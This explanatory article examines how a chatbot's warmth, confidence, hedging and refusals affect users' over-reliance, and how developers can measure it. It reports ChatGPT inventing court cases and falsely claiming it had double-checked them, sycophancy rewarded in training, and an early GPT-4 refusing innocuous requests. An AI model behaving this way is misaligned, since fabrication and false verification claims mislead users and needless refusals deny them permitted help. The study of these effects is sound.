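# How a chatbot's tone, personality and refusals affect whether users over-trust it

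## What complacency is and how developers set a model's style

The company behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT largely decides how friendly, certain, human and agreeable its answers sound, and how readily it declines requests. A chatbot can make the same mistake in any of these styles. Complacency means checking a system's output less than its error rate warrants. The term comes from research on pilots and other operators of automated machines, and researchers now ask whether a chatbot's style can make its users complacent too.

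In early 2023, Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer with some thirty years of litigation experience, asked ChatGPT for court decisions that would save a client's claim. The client had hurt a knee on a flight and was suing the airline Avianca, which argued that the claim came too late. ChatGPT produced the decisions, and Schwartz's firm filed them. The judge's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023) established that six of the decisions filed did not exist. Schwartz said they looked right because they had case captions, judges from the correct places and legal analysis that "sounded authentic". He searched for one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and could not find it, but told the court he had thought it might be unpublished or hard to access. When he asked ChatGPT for its source, the reply, reproduced in the AI Incident Database (a public catalogue of AI failures), began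 with an apology for earlier confusion. It then stated that a double-check had confirmed the case and that he would find it on Westlaw and LexisNexis, two standard legal databases.

The chatbot's manner may not explain all of this. Castel called it "highly dubious" that Schwartz could not imagine ChatGPT inventing several cases, found that he had acted in bad faith, and described the legal analysis in *Varghese* as gibberish. Schwartz also faced sanctions, which gave him a reason to say that ChatGPT had fooled him. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested the effect of manner more directly. They told 477 people that they were helping to test a health assistant, had each of them submit one question, and gave a false answer in a more or less conversational style. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that participants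 found the false information more credible when the style was more conversational. One of the false claims was that ginger can work better than chemotherapy against cancer. However, participants only rated credibility and did not have to choose a treatment.

### Trust, reliance and complacency

Trust and reliance need separate definitions because how users rate a system can differ from what they do with it. Trust is a user's attitude towards a system, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. Reliance is what the user does with the system's output, such as adopting its answer. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, treating reliance as an action that may result from trust and that an observer can see and count.

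Overreliance is accepting a wrong answer, and underreliance is rejecting a right one. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) also counts it as overreliance when someone gives a system a task it should not have at all, but experimenters can score only the narrower kind answer by answer. Both errors do harm, and a change of style can easily reduce one while increasing the other. If a chatbot sounded so untrustworthy that users believed nothing it said, they would never accept its wrong answers, but they would also reject all its right ones.

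Trust and reliance often go together, but not always. A tired programmer may think poorly of a chatbot's code and paste it in anyway because reading it would take an hour, while a colleague who thinks highly of the same chatbot may still run every test. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people also rely on systems to save time, reduce their workload or see what the system can do, whatever their opinion of it. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026) reports something similar among software engineers. Most of them would not put a language model's code into a live product without human review, yet nineteen described habits of overreliance, chiefly that they now turned to the model before other resources.

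Complacency means checking less often than one should. Suppose that checking an answer takes two minutes and catches any error, and that acting on a wrong answer wastes an hour. Checking every answer then saves time on average if more than one answer in thirty is wrong. A user who never checks a chatbot that errs once in ten answers is therefore complacent, even on a day when every answer is right and no overreliance occurs. Never checking a pocket calculator isn't complacent, because calculators so rarely err. Some researchers have instead held that complacency shows only when an error slips through, but Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) object in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* that this is somewhat circular, because it makes the bad outcome part of the definition.

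### From cockpits to chatbots

The idea of complacency took shape in aviation. Investigators of several major incidents cited pilots' inadequate monitoring of an automated system, and psychologists then studied the problem in the laboratory. According to Merritt and colleagues, definitions now broadly agree on three elements: a person monitors an automated system, does so less often than some standard requires, and performs worse as a result. Complacency affects both experts and novices.

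Reliable automation makes complacency worse. People who operate systems that fail once in ten million hours of use tend to underestimate the chance of an error, according to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*. In one experiment that Merritt and colleagues describe, operators with several tasks at once grew most complacent when the automation was highly and constantly reliable, but reliability made no difference for operators with a single task. Those with several tasks had shifted their attention to the manual ones, which may be a sensible way to divide attention until the automation fails. Complacency persisted even when two research teams put the automated task in the middle of the screen, so where people look doesn't fully explain it.

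Merritt and colleagues' own survey gives another reason not to treat trust as a stand-in for checking. They asked 475 people online how often they would monitor various automated systems under a heavy workload. People's attitudes towards monitoring predicted their answers (a correlation of −0.42 with complacency), even after accounting for a questionnaire measure of their general tendency to trust machines. The scenarios were hypothetical, so this is evidence about intentions.

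Cockpit designers put a lot of effort into making faults visible, with gauges and warnings, but a chatbot's errors look just like its correct answers. Schwartz's invented cases, for example, came with docket numbers. Ibrahim and colleagues note that language models present invented content in the same fluent, often confident language as facts, and that citations, tidy structure and assertive phrasing can add an air of expertise.

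Users also get no warning when a chatbot is wrong, and they turn out to need one. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss a series of two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability with a chatbot. Some of the chatbots were instructed to argue for the right answer every time, and others for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the always-right chatbot persuaded them 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and Jones and colleagues found no real difference between the two. Five conversations without feedback were not enough for participants to learn to distrust a chatbot that was always wrong. The questions were ones that most people find hard and feel unsure about, so the result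 may not carry over to subjects that users know well, but users mostly ask chatbots questions that they cannot answer themselves.

This last difference may be the most important. A pilot who suspects the autopilot can check the other instruments and is trained to read them. A chatbot's user often has no similar check available, and a question about a career or a marriage may have no agreed answer. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, Chiara Marcoccia, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro asked about small visual details in films that few people remember, such as the colour of a team's shirts. With advice from an AI that was regularly wrong, participants gave a third as many right answers and felt more than twice as confident, according to a Hungarian press report, PCWPlus' *A téves AI-tanácsoktól háromszor pontatlanabbak lettek az emberek*.

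All this makes it hard for users to avoid complacency as it is defined. The right amount of checking depends on the error rate, which a chatbot's user rarely knows for the question at hand. The user has to judge by the answer itself, including its tone.

### Warmth and competence

Fiske, Cuddy and Glick argue in *Universal dimensions of social cognition* that when social animals meet a stranger, they must immediately judge whether the stranger means well or ill, and then whether the stranger can act on that intent. They call the judgement of intent warmth and the judgement of ability competence. When researchers describe a chatbot as warm, they mean that its wording leads users to infer friendliness and good intent. Users can make this inference without knowing whether the chatbot has any intent.

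People do seem to make the inference about machines. *Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2023) reports nine studies on systems ranging from smart vacuum cleaners to chess programs. People saw a system as warmer when it pursued interests aligned with human ones, and as more competent when it operated independently of human oversight. *The silicon service spectrum* found that warmth and competence account for most of how people perceive chatbots. The models that seemed warmest were of middling competence.

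Whether warmth or competence raises trust more is less clear. *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them* reviews research suggesting that warmth matters more between people, and *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) interprets earlier work on AI the same way. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) found the reverse in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*. They instructed Google's Gemini 2.0 to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and competence, in all nine combinations. Fifty-eight people talked to it and rated it on seven-point scales. Going from minimal to maximal competence raised trust by 2.3 points, and the same step in warmth raised it by 0.6. Warmth had a larger effect on how human the chatbot seemed (1.3 points), and competence had no detectable effect on that rating.

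The ranking partly reflects how low the competence scale started. People rated the chatbot about three points less useful at the minimal competence setting than at the maximal one, and no developer would ship a chatbot that poor. Going from medium to maximal, which is closer to the range a company would consider, competence added only a third of a point of trust and warmth added nothing measurable. These results are also ratings. Yazan (2026) instead measured whether people agreed with the chatbot's answers, and found that a warm style raised agreement when the chatbot was wrong.

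A chatbot's wording can signal both goodwill and knowledge without making its answers any more accurate, which is uncomfortable for developers. For example, a friendly greeting suggests goodwill, and a flat assertion suggests knowledge.

### Where developers set the style

A model's persona is the stable character it presents through its wording, manner and statements about itself. It forms over several stages rather than from a single setting, and some of it is unintended. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document released with GPT-4 in March 2023, describes the training stages in unusual detail.

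A model that has learned only to predict text from the internet has no consistent style. Developers start to give it one by training it to imitate example replies that human trainers write. If the trainers write cheerfully, the model will too. For GPT-4, OpenAI also included machine-written examples of the style it wanted for refusals.

Next come preference ratings. People rank several replies to the same input from best to worst, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict the average rater's preference, and training then pushes the chatbot towards replies that score well. Raters compare whole replies, so whatever pleases them about the manner goes into the score along with the substance. Raters who enjoy agreement can thus reward sycophancy, which means agreeing with or praising users regardless of whether they are right. Style can also go wrong here through plain vagueness. OpenAI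 found that its models sometimes misbehaved where the instructions to raters had been underspecified, and that an early version of GPT-4 refused innocuous requests and hedged too much. (Hedging is wording that signals uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure, but".)

A written behaviour specification states explicitly what the developer wants. OpenAI turned such rules into training signals by giving GPT-4 itself a human-written rubric and having it sort replies into categories, such as a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal, disallowed content, or a safe answer. Training then rewarded the chatbot for refusing requests known to be harmful and for answering requests known to be safe. One of the printed rubrics has eighteen options and distinguishes refusals that give reasons from bare refusals. A bare refusal consists of an apology starting with "I" and a statement of inability, with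 no reasons, no mention of safety or policy, and no use of the word "we".

After training, developers can further shape a model's style with a system prompt, a block of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message and that users normally do not see. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) prints one for a persona named "Objective". The prompt describes the model as a "rigorous, honest assistant" and instructs it to push back directly when the user is wrong, not to treat a more forceful repetition of a claim as new evidence, and never to project false confidence. Kadambi and colleagues also used prompting to produce their nine combinations. A few paragraphs of text can make the same model come across quite differently.

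Users can often make the last adjustments themselves, by picking a personality from a menu or leaving a standing instruction such as "be brief and don't flatter me". These settings affect one person's conversations and a system prompt affects one product, whereas training affects everything built on the model. OpenAI acknowledged that training-stage choices are difficult because whether a reply is acceptable often depends on the setting; a threat may be appropriate in a short story but not in a chatbot for children.

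### What OpenAI wrote about overreliance in March 2023

The system card also contains about a page on overreliance, which proposed several ideas that experimenters have since taken up. It defines overreliance as occurring when users "excessively trust and depend on the model", which combines trust and reliance. Three of its statements concern style. OpenAI offered them as conjectures or early findings without describing any supporting experiment, and later experiments bear on each.

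OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 still made things up, often more convincingly than earlier models, for instance because its tone was authoritative or because the error appeared among accurate details. The company expected overreliance to grow as models improved, because users who find a model truthful on subjects they know will come to trust it on subjects they don't, and its remaining errors will then do more harm. This matches the cockpit finding about reliable machines. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) later found that people relied on strongly worded answers about 65% of the time.

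OpenAI reported that it had made GPT-4 stricter with requests that broke its content policy and more open to requests that it could safely fulfil, partly to discourage users from disregarding refusals. OpenAI did not explain the reasoning, but it may have been that people who keep meeting pointless refusals learn to ignore them or work around them. According to the card, GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, but OpenAI gave no figure for whether users took its refusals more seriously.

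The statement about hedging is the most surprising, because OpenAI listed hedging language among its existing defences against overreliance but then reported that some early studies suggested the opposite effect. Users may "develop trust in the model's cautious approach", perhaps because hedges in some places make them think the unhedged statements are reliable. That would be fine if the model hedged in the right places, but OpenAI warned that it does not always admit its limits accurately. The card does not give the design or size of these studies.

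OpenAI added that users might pay less attention to hedges and refusals over time. This seems somewhat at odds with the worry that hedges win trust, since hedges are unlikely to reassure users who no longer notice them. Both could be true if a chatbot's caution earns trust in the first weeks and users keep that trust after they stop noticing the caution. A single-session experiment would miss this later effect.

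The card urged companies that build products on OpenAI's models to document what their systems can and cannot do, tell users to evaluate outputs critically, avoid implying that the systems are human, and consider how changes to the systems' "style, tone, or perceived personality" might affect users. It did not suggest which style to choose.

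## Measuring whether a style makes people over-trust

In 2023, OpenAI urged companies to learn how a chatbot's tone will affect their users. A company can test this before release by showing two groups of people the same mix of right and wrong answers, with each group seeing a different style. It then records which answers people use and which they check. Most of the effort goes into making sure the groups differ only in the style they see.

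### Setting up the test

The developer starts with questions that resemble what its users ask and have a known right answer, and prepares one right and one plausible wrong answer to each. How often people agree with these answers depends largely on the questions chosen. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) deliberately used questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. When the language model gave no explanation or sources, participants agreed with 78.2% of its wrong answers and only 67.2% of its right ones, which the paper attributes to the questions. Because a figure like 78% means little on its own, the developer should compare styles on the same questions.

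A small set of questions may also be unrepresentative in a way nobody notices. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave each participant eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Everyone got the same four, which made the groups comparable, and another four drawn at random from a larger pool, so that the result did not depend on a handful of problems.

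Next, the developer writes each answer once and rewrites that text in each style. Asking the model for a new answer in each style would be quicker, but the warm and neutral answers might then differ in their facts, and people might react to those differences instead of the style. Someone who doesn't know the purpose of the test should compare the pairs, because a rewrite can easily drop a caveat or add a "definitely", which makes the answer sound more certain as well as more friendly.

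Friendly rewrites also tend to be longer, because they add a greeting at the start and an offer of more help at the end. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) found that longer explanations raised people's confidence in an answer without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. If the warm version is forty words longer, a developer cannot know whether the warmth or the length changed users' trust. Trimming the warm version helps if it removes nothing of substance. Otherwise the developer can add a third version, a neutral answer padded to the same length with neutral sentences.

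The versions should also match in readability. A warm rewrite may use shorter sentences and plainer words, and people may accept an answer more readily because it is easier to follow. Comparing average sentence length, word length and layout across the versions will catch most of these differences. The comparison should include bullet points and links, which can make an answer look better researched.

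A computer then decides at random, for each participant and each question, whether to show the right or the wrong answer. If some questions always came with wrong answers, those questions might also be harder, and the developer would be comparing hard questions with easy ones. Palod and colleagues made half of the answers wrong because people who accept everything from a nearly perfect model are right most of the time, which makes every condition seem to work well. Including this many wrong answers also saves money, since at a 5% error rate a thousand answers would give only fifty chances to observe overreliance.

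Participants in a test like this use a much worse chatbot than real users do. People watch reliable machines less closely, so the test may well understate how complacent they would be with a good model. Withholding the correct answers until the end should help, because participants who get no feedback are slow to notice how often a chatbot is wrong.

Researchers should assign styles at random, because people who would choose a chatty assistant may also check its answers less. It is harder to decide whether each person should see one style or both. In *Rel-A.I*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) had the same people use both of the chatbots being compared, since people differ a lot in how they read a phrase like "I think it's". This design also needs fewer participants. But someone who uses a cheerful chatbot and a plain one in the same sitting may react to the contrast. Showing each person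 one style is closer to ordinary use, because most users of a product know only its default tone. At the end, each participant should rate how warm the chatbot seemed. If the ratings don't differ between the groups, the rewriting failed to change perceived warmth, and finding no effect on behaviour isn't evidence that warmth has no effect.

Participants also need a reason to judge answers carefully. Palod and colleagues paid people three dollars for taking part and 25 cents for each correct judgement of whether an answer was right. They recruited high-school graduates, who could follow the explanations but not solve the problems, to isolate the effect of the explanations. A developer worried about complacency instead needs participants who can check the answers if they choose to. For example, in *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) let participants search the web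 and used a browser extension to log the pages they opened.

### What to calculate

The two main measures are conditional probabilities, with the vertical bar meaning "given that":

Overreliance = P(user adopts answer | answer wrong)

Underreliance = P(user rejects answer | answer right)

To estimate overreliance, the developer divides the number of wrong answers that users adopted by the number of wrong answers they saw. To estimate underreliance, the developer divides the number of right answers that users rejected by the number of right answers they saw.

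Neither formula distinguishes users the chatbot influenced from users who already agreed with it, so someone who already believed the wrong answer counts as overrelying. Researchers disagree about such cases. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice. Ten used a definition that counts these cases as overreliance, and another ten used one that leaves out everyone who agreed with the AI from the start.

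The switch fraction deals with coincidence by asking for the user's own answer first:

Switch fraction = users who move to the AI's answer ÷ users who disagreed with it at first

Suppose that a hundred people see a wrong answer. Fifty had already picked it and keep it, and ten of the other fifty switch to it. Overreliance is then 60%, but the switch fraction is only 20%. The switch fraction also counts people who move from a wrong answer to a right one, which is what an assistant is for, so the developer should calculate it separately for right and wrong advice. Asking for a first answer may also change how people behave, since they may want to defend it, whereas many people turn to a chatbot because they have no answer yet.

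Published rates are hard to compare because their denominators vary. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, reports that the AI misled people on 1.7% of occasions when they were right at first, and that they missed 3.9% of their opportunities for help. These rates are much lower than the 78% above, and most of the gap could come from differences in the definition and the questions. If an experiment recruits people who don't know the answers, few of them will be right at first, so few can be misled in this sense.

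None of these measures captures checking, so the test needs a verification rate:

Verification rate = answers the user checks ÷ answers the user sees

How often people check the chatbot's answers is the closest measure of complacency, and it also helps explain a rise in overreliance. A warm style might stop people checking, or they might check as often as before and still side with the chatbot. A reminder to check would help only in the first case.

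The verification rate doesn't measure how well users check an answer. They may open a web page without reading it, or ask a second chatbot that repeats the first one's mistake. More detailed logs help somewhat. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* used recordings of 77 people who worked on a quiz, an article summary and a trip plan with a chatbot whose answers included plausible misinformation. According to the summary in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), the people who overrelied most often pasted whole paragraphs, skipped reading the task properly, and accepted misinformation even after hesitating over it. Whole-paragraph pastes are easy to count, so a developer could use them as a warning sign, although pasting does no harm if the user has read the paragraph first.

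### A hypothetical example

The numbers in this example are invented. The model is wrong on 5% of questions. With a neutral style, users adopt 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. With a warm style, they adopt 96% of the right answers and 58% of the wrong ones. Users who reject a wrong answer find the right one half the time, and users who reject a right answer end up without it.

| Outcome per 1,000 questions | Neutral | Warm |
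|---|---|---|
| Right answer adopted | 855 | 912 |
| Right answer rejected | 95 | 38 |
| Wrong answer adopted | 20 | 29 |
| Wrong answer rejected, right one found | 15 | 10.5 |
| Wrong answer rejected, right one not found | 15 | 10.5 |
| **User ends up right** | **870** | **922.5** |

Average accuracy can hide complacency. The warm style raises users' accuracy from 87.0% to about 92.3% because the model is nearly always right and users argue with it less. But users also become worse at catching its mistakes, and the errors they accept rise from 2.0% to 2.9% of all questions, an increase of nearly half. A developer who looked only at average accuracy would miss this and ship the warm style.

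The general formula makes it clear when the balance tips. If *e* is the model's error rate, *U* is underreliance, *O* is overreliance and *r* is the chance of finding the right answer after rejecting a wrong one, then

Users' accuracy = (1 − *e*)(1 − *U*) + *e*(1 − *O*)*r*

Switching from the neutral style to the warm one raises users' accuracy by 6 percentage points on questions that the model gets right. On questions that it gets wrong, users reject its answers 18 points less often. Half of those rejections would have led to the right answer, so accuracy falls by 9 points. If the model's error rate is *e*, the two styles give equal accuracy when 0.06(1 − *e*) = 0.09*e*, which gives an error rate of 40%. The warm style is more accurate below that rate and less accurate above it.

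A test in which half of the answers are wrong can therefore rank the styles incorrectly. Accuracy in the test would be 60.0% for the neutral style and 58.5% for the warm one, but the warm style would be more accurate in the product. The developer should measure overreliance and underreliance in the test and put them into the formula with the product's real error rate. The developer should also use that rate to calculate what Palod and colleagues call false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. For the neutral style, false trust would be about 31% in the test and 2.3% in the product, even if users behaved the same way in both.

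Accuracy also gives every failure the same weight. In the example, the warm style spares users about 62 failures in which they reject the chatbot's answer and end up without the right one, but adds nine in which they accept an error. The warm style is therefore the better choice if an accepted error does less than about seven times the harm of the other kind of failure. That may be true for a quiz app, but it probably isn't for drug doses. Someone who wrongly doubts a correct dose may only lose ten minutes phoning a pharmacist, while someone who accepts a wrong one may take an overdose. Developers have to estimate the harm of an accepted error from their knowledge of the product, because experiments on tone won't measure it.

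Something similar happens in real data. Palod and colleagues found that people judged answers with 60.4% accuracy whether they saw the model's raw working or a short case for and against its answer. The published rates imply that people who saw the raw working accepted about 55% of the wrong answers, while those who saw the case for and against accepted about 47%. With 25 people in each group, that gap could easily be chance, but the identical accuracy figures would have hidden it even if it were real. Yazan and colleagues likewise found no effect of warmth on accuracy when they pooled right and wrong answers.

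### Why ratings cannot replace behaviour

Users' ratings of their trust in a chatbot, or their satisfaction with it, can differ widely from their behaviour, although collecting ratings costs far less than measuring behaviour. Zhou and colleagues had people play a trivia game with a chatbot that showed only the opening of its answer, such as "I'm certain it's...". Players could rely on the hidden answer, which won or lost them points, or say that they would look it up themselves. When greetings such as "I'm happy to help!" came before some of the answers, ratings of the chatbot's warmth rose by 33% on average but reliance rose by only 1.7%, so a developer who went by the warmth ratings would greatly overestimate the change in behaviour.

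Users' ratings of a chatbot are some evidence of how much they rely on it. When Zhou and colleagues grouped players by how their view of the chatbot had changed, the groups that saw it as more competent also relied on it more, with a very strong correlation (0.96). But a correlation between groups does not show that a style change that affects ratings will also affect behaviour. In *Personalized to Persuade*, for instance, the assistant's tone affected how far it shifted people's confidence in the experts but had no detectable effect on their decisions.

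A trust score doesn't measure whether the chatbot deserved the trust, and a better questionnaire would not solve this. A rise from four to five on a seven-point scale is an improvement if users had been rejecting right answers, but not if they had been accepting wrong ones. *Trust Me on This* (2026), a study of model answers based on retrieved documents, found that people's trust judgements did not always match the quality of the answers. Satisfaction scores have the same problem, because users who never discover an error have no reason to be unhappy with it. Ratings are still worth collecting alongside data on behaviour, partly because a style that users dislike will not last long in a product.

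### How many people the test needs

Small effects need large samples because the required number grows with the inverse square of the effect: half the effect takes four times the data. For the usual standards (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, and a 5% chance of a false alarm), the number of wrong answers that users must judge in each style is roughly

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

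where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the overreliance rates of the two styles. The invented example, with 40% against 58%, needs only about 120 judgements per style. A rise from 40% to 45% needs about 1,530. To detect an effect of 1.7 points around a rate of 50%, roughly the size of the greeting effect, takes about 13,600.

These figures assume that every judgement is independent, which is false when one person makes several, because some people check every answer and others check none. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, 82 of the 199 participants looked at ordinary websites on all six questions and 63 on none. A fourth judgement from someone who never checks adds little to the first three. The standard correction multiplies the required number of judgements by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of judgements per person and *ρ* is the correlation between them. With four wrong answers per person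 and an assumed correlation of 0.3, detecting the five-point difference requires about 730 people per style.

The experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had 309 participants on average. Under the same assumptions, a study with that many people split between two styles would reliably detect only differences of about eleven points or more. If such a study finds no effect of tone, there may still be a smaller effect that would matter to a company with millions of users. The developer should therefore decide beforehand how large an increase in overreliance it would tolerate, and recruit enough people to detect an increase of that size.

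*Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) shows how little a small sample can establish. It reanalyses another part of Zhou and colleagues' work, in which fifty people played the trivia game on five topics. Only eight of the thirty differences in reliance between topics were clearly distinguishable from zero. Wang and Hu estimate that a second study of the same size would differ from the first by an average of 3.5 points per comparison. Assuming that the topic never matters would give an error of 4.6 points.

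Zhou and colleagues hoped that companies would run their game before each release, but recruiting hundreds of people for every new tone is slow. Language models could play the users instead. Wang and Hu tried this with openly available models, and even the best missed the human reliance rates by 22.5 points on average. One small model looked up every answer. Another relied on 83% of college mathematics answers that opened with an expression of doubt, while people relied on about 15%. Frontier models, which they didn't test, may do better, but a developer would have to confirm that against human data before using them. The choice of simulated user can affect results as much as the system being tested. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), replacing one version of Claude Sonnet with another as the simulated customer changed the same assistant's measured success by nearly nine points.

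### Beyond single answers

These measures assume that a user either accepts or rejects an answer. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim and colleagues argue that this mostly isn't true of chatbots, because a conversation has no single moment of decision, a long answer may be partly right, and a question about a relationship may have no right answer to score against. They think the lack of suitable measures is one reason evidence of overreliance on language models is still scarce. They searched 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database and found more cases of overreliance as AI spread, but we can't calculate a rate from this count because nobody records the times when users caught the error.

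For writing and coding, researchers have proposed measuring how much of the model's text users keep. Edit distance counts the changes needed to turn one text into another, and sentences or paragraphs can also be compared by meaning. The researchers would also track reliance from turn to turn to see whether an early suggestion influences the user's later decisions. For fluent and persuasive answers, they recommend inserting deliberate errors, plotting how often people rely on answers against how often those answers are right, and tracking whether people check. They note that heavy reliance with little checking may indicate a problem even when the usual measures look fine.

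Their most ambitious proposal is to judge reliance by what happens to the user afterwards. Overreliance would then mean relying on the model and not achieving the desired outcome. The developer could measure this at once for a factual question, but for advice it might take days or weeks. This definition covers questions with no agreed answer, but it can mistake bad luck for overreliance, since someone can follow sound career advice and still not get the job. Random assignment largely solves this problem when comparing styles, because bad luck should affect both groups about equally. Luck still adds noise, however, so the study needs even more participants.

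Ibrahim and colleagues proposed these measures but did not test them. The planted errors are the easiest to adopt because they need only a small change to the test above. A developer could put one wrong opening time into an otherwise correct trip plan, give half the participants a warm version and the other half a neutral one, and count how many finished plans still contain the mistake.

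## How warm and how human to sound

Two experiments by the same three researchers tested whether stylistic touches such as a greeting, an emoji or a human name affect what users decide. A warm style made people agree more often with wrong answers in one experiment, but a plain style was the most persuasive in the other. Both experiments kept the substance of the answers the same across styles, which matters because training a model to be warm can also make its answers less accurate and more sycophantic.

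### The options

Suppose someone asks when a tax return is due, and the plain answer is "The deadline is 31 January." A developer could make this answer sound warmer or more human in at least six ways.

| Option | Example |
|---|---|
| Greeting and praise | "Great question! The deadline is 31 January." |
| Emojis | "The deadline is 31 January 😊" |
| Empathy | "Tax forms can be stressful. The deadline is 31 January." |
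| First-person talk | "I'm happy to help. The deadline is 31 January." |
| Name and character | "Alex here, your tax buddy! The deadline is 31 January." |
| Reference to the user's background | "For a freelance designer like you, the deadline is 31 January." |

Some of these also imply something about the answer itself. The last one suggests that the chatbot has looked up the rules for freelancers, even if the date is the same for everyone. First-person phrases can have the same effect. "I'm happy to help" is harmless enough, but "I double-checked this for you" is a claim about how reliable the answer is. A developer who wants to change only the presentation should look for such claims and remove the false ones.

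### What makes a chatbot seem human

Anthropomorphism means attributing human characteristics to something that isn't human. Developers can encourage it but may not be able to prevent it. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement* (2025), Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with OpenAI's GPT-4o for about four minutes. Participants knew it was a chatbot, and its instructions stopped it from claiming human characteristics. Even so, 68% described it as somewhat or completely humanlike, and 75% rated it as conscious.

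When participants explained what had made the chatbot seem human or not, 32% mentioned how the conversation flowed, 24% how well it understood their perspective, and 23% how fast it replied. Only 5.5% mentioned empathy, and fewer than 0.5% mentioned warmth. A chatbot that uses no emojis will therefore probably still seem human to many people, because it replies fluently and to the point.

In a second experiment, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues varied the chatbot's style for 2,400 people in six countries. One set of changes, to its appearance and delivery, gave it a name such as Alex, a picture of a person instead of a robot, slang, emojis, and replies that varied in length and speed. The other set, to its social behaviour, added warmth, empathy, follow-up questions and matching of the user's style. Each set alone raised ratings of human-likeness by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, and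 the two together raised them by 0.39. The changes had no detectable effect on how intelligent or competent people thought the chatbot was.

Trust did not rise consistently either, whether measured by a questionnaire or by a trust game with real money. A design that raised trust in one country could lower it in another. This is thin evidence for building a separate style for each country, though, because only about a hundred of the 400 people in each country used each of the four versions. Each version also bundled several features, so we can't tell what a name or an emoji does by itself. And the conversations were open-ended chats on harmless subjects, so they can't show whether a humanlike chatbot makes people accept more errors.

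How a company describes its product may also matter. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports that people credit a model with different mental capacities when someone presents it as a companion. So a plain-sounding chatbot could still seem human if its slogan is about friendship.

### Warmth and agreement with wrong answers

Yazan and colleagues gave 199 participants six multiple-choice questions about obscure facts. Each participant used either a warm or a neutral chatbot for all six questions, and it gave wrong answers to three of them. For example, it answered "a mosquito" when the question was which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The correct answer is a tigress from Champawat. Participants could search the web as much as they liked.

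The warm answers were rewrites of the neutral ones. They opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and ended with an offer to explore the topic together. These additions probably made the answers longer. The experiment did not include neutral answers padded to the same length, so length may explain part of the effect.

With the warm chatbot, the log-odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were 0.72 higher (p = .030, meaning that a difference at least this large would turn up about 3% of the time if warmth did nothing). The odds are the chance of agreeing divided by the chance of not agreeing. Adding 0.72 to their logarithm multiplies the odds by *e*^0.72, or about 2.05. Yazan and colleagues don't give the agreement rate for each style, so suppose that people agree with 40% of wrong answers from a neutral chatbot:

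Odds with the neutral style = 0.40 ÷ 0.60 = 0.67

Odds with the warm style = 0.67 × 2.05 = 1.37

Agreement with the warm style = 1.37 ÷ (1 + 1.37) = 58%

This rise from 40% to 58% applies to one person facing one question. The average rise across a group is smaller, because participants differed a lot in how often they agreed, and a friendly tone can hardly change that for people who almost always or almost never agree. By a standard approximation, 40% would become about 53% for the group. That estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% range from 41%, which is almost no change, to 65%.

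Participants also rated how much they trusted chatbots in general. The warm style had about as much effect as being one standard deviation more trusting, for which the log-odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were 0.71 higher. The perceived difficulty of the question mattered far more than either. Participants were much less likely to agree with the chatbot when they thought a question was hard for it (log-odds were 1.87 lower per standard deviation).

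Warmth raised agreement with right answers (+0.66, p = .057) by nearly as much as with wrong ones, so there is no reason to think that the effects differ. Yazan and colleagues stress the wrong answers because only that result passed the usual 5% threshold. The simplest reading is that people agree more with a warm chatbot whether it is right or wrong. The researchers had predicted this, but the result for all the answers together fell a little short of the threshold (p = .077).

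Accuracy did not fall detectably, even on the questions the chatbot got wrong (p = .35). This is compatible with people accepting more of its wrong answers, because each question had four options, and someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could easily pick another wrong one. If warmth led that person to accept the chatbot's answer instead, overreliance went up and accuracy stayed the same.

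Warmth had no detectable effect on whether participants checked the chatbot's answers by opening other websites or asking another AI either. The researchers think warmth makes users more likely to believe the chatbot after they check, when search results contradict it. If so, reminding users to check would do little to counter the effect. But the estimates for checking were very imprecise, so a large drop remains possible, and nobody measured what participants were thinking when the sources conflicted. Only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's warmth when explaining how they had decided whether to trust it.

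### Warmth and persuasion

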